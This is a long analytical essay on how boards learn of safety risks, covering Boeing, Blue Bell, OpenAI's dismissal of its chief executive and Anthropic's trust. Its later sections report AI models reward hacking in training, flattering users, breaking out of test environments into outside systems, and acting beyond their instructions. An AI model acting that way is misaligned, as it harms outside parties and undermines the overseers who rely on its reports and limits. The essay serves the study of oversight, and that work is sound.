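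Boeing's directors asked managers little about aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. In both, software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Zurn (2021) recounts in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that no director asked about the safety implications of the aircraft's larger engines when the board approved it in 2011, according to three people who were present. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it concentrated on finance and production and never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. Managers' regular reports to the board contained no safety information either.

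After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before sending the directors a half-page email. He wrote that the company believed the fleet was safe, and did not mention the MCAS software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, soon estimated that without a correction the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's analysis supported that estimate. Meanwhile, directors had begun to learn about the software from newspapers. One forwarded a summary of press coverage to Muilenburg, who then told the board that an article in *The Wall Street Journal* was "categorically false".

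The board first discussed the crash 25 days after it happened, on an optional telephone call. At its regular meeting in December, it set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash. In February, two weeks before the second crash, it decided to postpone any investigation until the regulators had finished theirs.

In April 2019, the directors discussed the aircraft for more than two hours and examined MCAS critically for the first time. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. His admission is rare evidence that a report could have changed a decision, though he was under attack and had an interest in blaming poor information instead of his own judgment.

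Even the reforms show how easily safety reporting can cover the wrong thing. Muilenburg added safety figures to his monthly report in March 2019, but they covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses among employees, not the safety of the aircraft. The board also set up a committee to examine how the company designed and built aircraft, but the committee's chairman was the only director at more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions.

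### What the judges inferred, and the Caremark duty

Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty of oversight named after the 1996 case *Caremark*. They must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about the company's central risks reaches them, and then pay attention to it. They can breach this duty by making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or by having one and deliberately ignoring what comes through it.

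Blue Bell defended its reporting by pointing to its sanitation manual, its outside auditors, the controls that food regulators required, and its managers' regular briefings to the board on operations. A lower court accepted this defence and dismissed the case, reasoning that the shareholder's real complaint was that the system had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court answered that a company can nominally comply with food regulations while its directors have no system of their own for monitoring food safety.

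Strine based his inference on the board having no food safety committee, no regular time in its meetings for the subject, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important safety reports. Alarming results accumulated below board level and nothing about them appeared in the minutes, so the court could reasonably infer that nobody expected managers to tell the board. If managers had been required to send the board a listeria report every quarter, a missing report would itself have been a warning.

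In the Boeing case, Zurn let the shareholders proceed on both grounds because they had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and that it then ignored the plain warning of the first crash. According to a passage quoted in Weil (2021), a law firm's note, a judge may reasonably conclude that no information clearing the directors exists if the documents a company hands over contain none.

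The inference gives directors a strong reason to put safety on the agenda and keep a record. It may also encourage them to write minutes with a future judge in mind, as World Bank staff wrote cautiously for their evaluators. An entry that directors "discussed safety" for half an hour would be useful in court, but it reveals little about whether anyone asked a hard question.

Shareholders seldom win such cases. Judges have called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is a reporting system that turns out to be poor. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders can pursue it only if they show at the outset, with specific facts, that a majority of the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Boeing's shareholders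 made that showing for their claim against the directors but not for the one against the company's officers, some of whom had known far more than the directors.

Directors must set up a reporting system as well as respond to warnings, so they can't escape their duty by making sure they hear none. But the reporting requirement is easy to meet. A board that creates a committee, schedules four safety briefings a year and listens to them has probably met it, even if the briefings are too optimistic. The financial penalty may also be modest. JD Supra reports that Boeing's board agreed to settle for $237.5 million, about 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the crisis had cost it by 2020, before litigation.

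### Reports that bypass managers

Employees at both companies had seen safety problems. In the summer of 2018, an engineer and long-serving manager at the 737 MAX factory wrote to the head of the programme that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When he later said that the military had shut down larger operations over lesser safety problems, the programme head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization". Some complaints of this kind reached senior management, but none reached the board. Boeing's main internal channel for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, was run by middle managers and had no link to the directors.

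In an internal whistleblowing system, an outside firm typically takes reports by telephone or online, lets employees remain anonymous, and passes the reports to staff who can investigate. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied records from NAVEX, a large provider of these systems. They found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and that the sums involved were smaller. On this evidence, a high number of reports is more often a good sign than a sign that the company is getting worse.

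The number of reports depends both on how many problems a company has and on how willing employees are to report them. The following companies are invented:

| | Problems | Share reported | Reports | Problems left unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Company B | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Company C | 400 | 20% | 80 | 320 |

If most companies resemble A and B, companies with more reports will have fewer hidden problems and probably fewer lawsuits. But C has the most reports and by far the most hidden problems, so a director who knows only that the hotline received 80 reports can't tell whether that is a good sign.

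The correlation also doesn't show that a hotline prevents lawsuits. Managers who encourage complaints may also train their staff well and fix faults early, which would reduce lawsuits even without a hotline. Better evidence would come from companies that made reporting easier for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, such as a merger that brought in another firm's system.

The information a board receives from a reporting system also matters. In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's audit committee had a chart of substantiated internal cases in eight categories, including "Safety, Health & Environmental", sexual harassment and misuse of company time. A director could have read the chart without learning that anyone was worried about the aircraft.

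## What have the boards of AI developers been told, and what did they do?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its nonprofit board still controlled the company that built its models. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On paper, they were much freer to put safety first than Boeing's directors were. But they depended just as heavily on managers for information, and some came to believe they weren't getting it.

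Much of the public evidence about that board comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He sued OpenAI, Altman, company president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it himself. The witnesses spoke under oath, but the case was about the nonprofit's mission, so no verdict could settle whether the directors had received accurate safety reports.

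### What the directors heard about safety reviews

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on OpenAI's board, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

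The second complaint, about inaccurate accounts of the safety processes, is more serious. Managers may honestly have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented it as a research preview. But a director who is misinformed about the safety processes may believe that someone has checked a model when nobody has.

The main process in dispute was review by the Deployment Safety Board, a group from OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to evaluate new models before release. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Campbell didn't think this model posed a huge risk. She objected because she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed by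 the time its models became more dangerous.

Microsoft's corrected statement supports her factual claims. In June 2024 the company told *The New York Times* that the Indian test had not used GPT-4, then corrected itself and confirmed that Bing had run an early version of the model in India without the safety board's review.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review by chance. In her book *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey recounts that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had raised it. Hagey also describes a meeting at which Altman said that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one of them.

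A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Some press accounts of the trial merge this episode with the Indian test, which involved an earlier model. The directors objected to the Indian test because nobody told them Microsoft had deployed that model, and to the GPT-4 Turbo episode because they thought Altman had made a false statement.

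McCauley's testimony was broader than these two episodes. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reports that she described lies, resistance to oversight, and concerns from OpenAI's own senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also testified that other people at the company had begun to copy the behaviour.

How much a director should infer from two wrong statements depends on whether they have the same cause. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board, and that an honest but busy chief executive would misdescribe a safety review 10% of the time, while a chief executive who habitually misleads would do so 50% of the time. Two wrong statements with separate causes would raise her estimate to about 74%. If both came from a single misunderstanding about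 which launches needed review, the second would add no evidence, and her estimate would rise only to about 36%. The directors believed they were seeing a pattern, but someone who thought OpenAI had simply outgrown its procedures could accept most of the same facts and disagree.

If the safety board had routinely sent the directors a list of every launch and every approval, they would not have needed Altman's account of which reviews had taken place. The list would still have missed the Indian test if the people who kept it had not heard about the deployment.

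### The dismissal and its reversal

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's directors began to hear directly from senior managers. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, testified in a deposition that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, and that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Unlike the complaints at Boeing, the memo reached directors without going through the chief executive. But its evidence was mostly second-hand, and the directors did not ask Altman to respond to it before they fired him.

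On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity in the company, pressed for his return. Five days later he was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley left the board. McCauley testified that during those days she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

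The directors had heard bad news and acted on it, so this was not the deaf effect, but they could not make their decision last. Employees who had never heard about the missed reviews had no reason to think the dismissal concerned safety, and the board's vague statement didn't make the reason clear.

The directors might have done better to take a smaller step, such as requiring the Deployment Safety Board to report directly to them or asking outside lawyers to check what Altman had said about GPT-4 Turbo. Either would have produced documents they could later show to staff and investors. Toner has argued that they had to act quickly and in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. Her fear was plausible, given how fast he won the company back, but by acting in secret the directors also lost the chance to gather the evidence and allies they needed.

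OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The old directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman returned to the board and said he should have handled a disagreement with a former director more gracefully.

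When Toner gave her interview two months later, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the WilmerHale review. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a board can lose confidence in what it hears about safety without thinking that any current product is dangerous. Campbell's view of the Indian test is consistent with this. The summary does not settle Toner's main claim, that Altman misinformed the directors about safety reviews, but the full report may.

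Musk's side tried to fill this gap with an expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was responding to facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so his testimony is useful as a standard for boards but is not evidence of what Altman did. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

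OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own AI company. That makes Musk less credible as a champion of safety, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI's directors knew.

| Episode | Well supported | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft used it before the safety board had reviewed it | Who at OpenAI knew in time to stop it, and why nobody told the directors |
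| GPT-4 Turbo | McCauley swore that Altman misreported legal advice | What the lawyers had told him, and whether he misunderstood |
| Toner's seat on the board | She had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI | Whether Altman misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed |
| The dismissal | The directors no longer trusted Altman | How much safety reporting contributed to this |

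*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the deployment in India one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal, and the directors' testimony supports that. Nobody has shown that the board would have dismissed him over the deployment without senior managers' complaints about how he ran the company.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee for board-level oversight in May 2024. Altman was at first a member, so he helped review his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report from Tweakers, describes the committee's new power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. OpenAI also said that the committee had reviewed the assessment of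 o1, a model released that month, and would receive regular reports on later models.

In principle, this corrects two of the weaknesses the old directors described. The committee expects a report on each major model, and its power is easier to use because it can hold back one model without dismissing anyone. But Campbell worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, and a committee that can't judge a technical report has to rely on the people who wrote it.

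In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee part of their agreements with OpenAI, which also promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press story in The Independent, describes these agreements. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the four-person committee. He sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company but not on the company's own board, though he can attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

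That access lets Kolter compare what managers tell the company's directors with what they tell his committee. The agreements also make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee on its own. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms should its structure keep it from getting a good price when it goes public.

Kolter said that his committee could request delays until OpenAI had put particular protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of the committee delaying or changing a release.

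The most likely candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. In the statement CBS quotes, she does not mention the committee. Staff may have stopped the model before the committee had to consider it, perhaps because they expected the committee to object. Alternatively, the committee may have insisted on the delay and OpenAI may have preferred to present the decision as its managers' own.

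Kolter's public description of the committee's powers focuses on releases, but models can also cause harm during testing and internal use. That summer, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. To prevent a similar incident, the committee would need to receive reports on testing and internal use and be able to stop either.

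### Anthropic's trust and its seats on the board

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and gave their own company a different structure. It has an ordinary board of directors and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The lawyers who helped set up the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that Anthropic regards it as "a kind of modest experiment". The trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen its full share of the directors.

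This limit should make Anthropic more stable than OpenAI was. By the logic of Adams and Ferreira's model, it might also make the chief executive more candid with the trustees, although the trustees choose directors who can overrule him.

For years, outsiders could not tell who controlled Anthropic's trust. AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Fortune describes a Harvard Law School paper that identified the same weakness, a provision that let a supermajority of investors end the trust.

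It was also unclear which directors the trust had chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors held a majority of its board after Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out who the others were. He first counted Chris Liddell, a former White House official, then accepted that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive. In May another trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, stepped down, which by Kingston's count left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders.

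### What the stock-market filing added

Anthropic disclosed much more in its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. The trust holds a single "Class T" share, which carries no right to profits. The seven founders jointly hold a "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The table combines these terms with the powers in Anthropic's safety policy.

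| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Choosing and removing three directors | The trust |
| Choosing three other directors | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by the founders |
| Choosing or removing the seventh director | The trust, but only if the board's nominating committee consents |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Asking for an outside review of a Risk Report | The trust can request one |
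| Choosing the outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the trust as having the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, as does Anthropic's prospectus. But the trust's majority depends on the seventh seat. If all seven directors voted on whether to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the three chosen by shareholders supported him, the trust's three directors would need the seventh to agree with them. If the seventh sided with Amodei, the trust could not choose a replacement director without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

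Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, stock-exchange rules normally require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". That power has therefore let the company give an executive some say over whom the trust can appoint.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, interprets the terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees may care more about safety than outside investors would, but at OpenAI, staff with valuable shares backed the chief executive against the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to become much more powerful once enough founders have left.

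Unlike Blue Bell and Boeing, Anthropic has a board committee for its main safety risks. The safety and risk committee's current members are Narasimhan and Liddell. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the filing also warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose. If the board held back a model, that warning would make the decision easier to defend to shareholders.

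Anthropic's public-benefit status does not require its board to hold a model back. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Sarah Kreps, director of a technology policy institute at Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Experts also told the outlet that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

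### Has the trust changed a decision?

The trust has affected who sits on the board and therefore who reads the safety reports. In April 2026 it also gained some powers over the reports themselves. It has rights over outside reviews, and Anthropic is now formally required to brief it regularly. The company's announcement does not specify what the briefings must cover or whether they must come before a release. A briefing before a release could change the decision, unlike the Risk Report, which reaches the trust afterwards.

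The trustees also need to be able to recognise a weak argument. Early members included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control. By July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar; and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Anthropic planned to add a fifth. Kingston thought the group was well suited to dealing with foreign policy and economic disruption but less suited to dealing with the loss of human control over AI. Mowshowitz similarly sees it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees can hire or consult experts, but they first have to suspect that a report is missing something.

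There seems to be no public case of the trust changing a decision about training or releasing a model. The best place to look for one is a decision that cost Anthropic money, such as its delay in releasing the Mythos-class models. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had the first of these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them only to selected partners. He thinks this probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. He doesn't mention the trust in explaining the delay, but the trustees may have encouraged it, or he may have known they would object to an earlier release.

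Anthropic's Public Benefit Report of October 2026 ends with commentary from the trust. Trustees can use such commentary to put praise or criticism on record, and executives may want to earn the praise or avoid the criticism. But to show that they had changed a decision, the trustees would have to say what Anthropic had planned before they intervened.

An outside review requested by the trust is more likely to leave evidence of its influence than a trustee's private warning in a briefing, because readers can compare the published comments with any later changes to Anthropic's safeguards. A private warning could persuade Amodei to postpone a release without leaving any public record.

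The same secrecy makes the two companies hard to compare. The public knows about OpenAI's reporting failures in some detail because its directors dismissed the chief executive, journalists investigated, and Musk's lawyers later obtained sworn testimony. Nobody has had similar access to Anthropic's boardroom, so the lack of complaints from its directors is weak evidence that they are well informed. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, more people will be able to ask for its records. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand certain board documents if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing, as Boeing's shareholders did, but they usually do so only after something has gone badly wrong.

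## When have internal safety findings changed training and release?

Few of the known decisions to retrain, restrict or hold back a model seem to have involved the developer's board. In most cases, staff found a fault while training or testing the model, and managers decided what to do within days or weeks. The developers' accounts usually describe the finding and the decision, but they seldom name the managers who received the finding or mention any disagreement. The last column of the table shows whether the developer knew about the problem before it caused harm outside the company.

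| Case | Finding | Published trigger? | Decision | Time taken | Finding or harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers thought its behaviour seemed off | No | OpenAI released it, then withdrew it | Days from release to withdrawal | Finding, but OpenAI acted only after the harm |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out serious help with weapons | Yes | Release with stricter safeguards | Settled by the release date | Finding |
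| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | The model was learning to cheat in training | No | Undo part of the training | About three days | Finding |
| Anthropic's training tasks, April 2026 | Many tasks had faults, and some training had gone wrong | No | Freeze changes and rebuild the system | About a month | Finding, after faults had affected several models |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | It took unauthorised actions in internal use | No | Pause internal use, then restore some of it | Not disclosed | Minor harm |
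| Anthropic's security tests, July 2026 | Models had entered outsiders' real systems | No | Pause tests and some training | About three months to discover, then weeks of pauses | Harm |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks | Yes | Slow the release, then restrict access | About four weeks | Finding, soon after harm from other models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It didn't reliably stay within its authorisation | No | Don't release | Not disclosed | Finding |

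Only the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra followed from a threshold the developer had published beforehand. In both cases, the developer acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A rule like this can work even if the tests are poor, because staff don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Both times, the rule also led to a restricted release, which is much easier for a company to accept than cancelling the model.

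### Two warnings in the spring of 2025

In April 2025, some people testing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI says it released the update anyway because the test results and a trial with users looked good. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

A trial with users was very unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because people who enjoy flattery would rate the model highly, and the trial would tend to count that as a success. The testers' unease was vaguer than the figures, but it didn't depend on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI had no threshold for flattery, so its managers didn't have to resolve the conflict between the testers' unease and the figures before the release.

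When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the following month, its policy required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections.

Anthropic did not apply the protections everywhere. They included classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. That is about 12 million unchecked conversations a month. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to identify, which presumably limited the danger. The finding about Opus 4 had changed Anthropic's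 decision, but for eleven months the company did not notice that it had only partly carried out that decision.

During those months, a report that the classifiers were in place would have been true of the public product. Staff could have found the gap by comparing the number of conversations the model had with the number the classifiers checked, but not by checking only how well the classifiers performed on test questions.

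### Catching a fault during training

Developers improve their models through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores it receives. If it finds a way to score well without doing the task, it learns to cheat in this way, a problem called *reward hacking*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two signs of this that staff noticed in February while training Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

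Staff returned to a saved copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks so that it wouldn't learn them again. This is a good example of instrumental use, because Anthropic would otherwise presumably have continued from the later copy. The loss of training was also small. If staff check for a fault at regular intervals, and the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the training they lose when they find it will average half the time between checks. That is three and a half days for weekly checks and about fifteen for monthly ones, so managers have less reason to resist a finding that comes from frequent checks.

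In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before training continues. This would add a check while turning back is still fairly easy. Anthropic's staff turned back in February without such a requirement, but a requirement would make a team look for problems even if nobody had noticed anything strange. The safety case would be a self-rating if the team that wanted to continue training wrote it and nobody else checked it.

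Anthropic required Mythos Preview to pass a 24-hour review before wide internal use, according to the system card, which joanv quotes in a forum post. The review covered the model's *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, but joanv had many questions about the review's conclusion. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published six weeks later, acknowledged errors in the training, monitoring, evaluation and security of the same model. Anthropic judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable models. A one-day review can apply a company's existing tests, but it leaves little time to discover that the tests or the training process are faulty.

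### Freezing the training tasks

One of these errors had happened before. Models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer, and staff read it for signs of trouble. If training rewards or penalises that text, the model may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the scoring used in training. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found and fixed a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, and Redwood, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, argues that the company should have reworked its development process then.

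Anthropic made that larger change in April 2026. Its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, and people had to judge every task the automated monitors flagged. The company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. The company also flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions, and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze gave everyone time to act on flags they might otherwise have put off.

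But some reviewers had wrongly dismissed the monitors' flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training longer than necessary. This resembles the deaf effect, although the reviewers may just have had too many flags to judge each one carefully. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A later Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what the faulty tasks might have done. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that monitors or reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment concentrated faulty tasks that would normally be mixed with many sound ones, so it probably exaggerates the effect of leaving them in place.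 But it suggests that a reviewer who dismisses a flag on a badly designed task can be making a safety decision without realising it.

### Moving staff to security work

Early that April, Anthropic's security team also concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

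This is the clearest public example of a safety finding that led a company to reassign staff, a decision outsiders can rarely trace. The company knew by then how capable Mythos Preview was, and those capabilities made the model a more attractive target for thieves. A stolen model would also help competitors, so executives had an unusually strong reason to take the finding seriously.

Anthropic says that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that outside organisations ran on its behalf. It monitored some high-risk evaluations closely, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards.

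### How the July incidents came to light

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. The earliest had gone undetected since April, according to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which it began two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

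Reviewing a sample is a poor way to find rare events. If three incidents happened in three different runs, a random sample of 10% of the runs would have a 27% chance of including at least one, and even a sample of half the runs would miss all three about one time in eight. In the actual case, a competitor's bad news prompted the full search.

Anthropic took a long time to discover the incidents but acted quickly once it knew about them. It paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks while staff built a monitor that could stop a model mid-task. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, though some tasks were still waiting for a manual check or an updated monitor. Casar also asks in the letter whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand. If someone had, the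 case would look more like an ignored report than a slow discovery.

The tests before release had not given adequate warning either. In its later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, it still took offensive actions. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company has since added tests.

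### What OpenAI had learned before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had come across a related problem before July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company had not anticipated in its tests. In one case, it submitted its results to a public contest despite instructions to post them only in an internal channel. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

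The harm was trivial, but OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. OpenAI then restored limited access. The post doesn't say how long the pause lasted or who ordered it.

To check the new protections, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The protections caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine. It timed out, and the damage would probably have been limited even if it had worked. Still, reviewers should rate a failed action by what would have happened if it had succeeded.

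OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had restored access several weeks earlier. It therefore knew about these failures before the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which its models were apparently trying to do better on an evaluation. The earlier failures were quite similar, since the long-running model had also acted outside its permitted environment and, on another task, had tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

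OpenAI used that finding to make one model safer for its own staff. It isn't publicly known whether the security evaluators received the same warning, or whether the new monitor covered their tests. A finding can change the decision about one model without affecting other teams' work. The World Bank had a similar weakness, since managers used status reports to correct individual projects but rarely to change a whole portfolio.

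OpenAI, like Anthropic, paused training after the harm had occurred. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) found the two companies' explanations of their incidents similar. Both pointed to flaws in their reinforcement learning tasks, and Anthropic staff had been trying to repair theirs since at least the spring. The harm evidently led executives to accept a larger interruption than the earlier findings had, though it also gave them new information about how serious the problem was.

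### Astra and its successor

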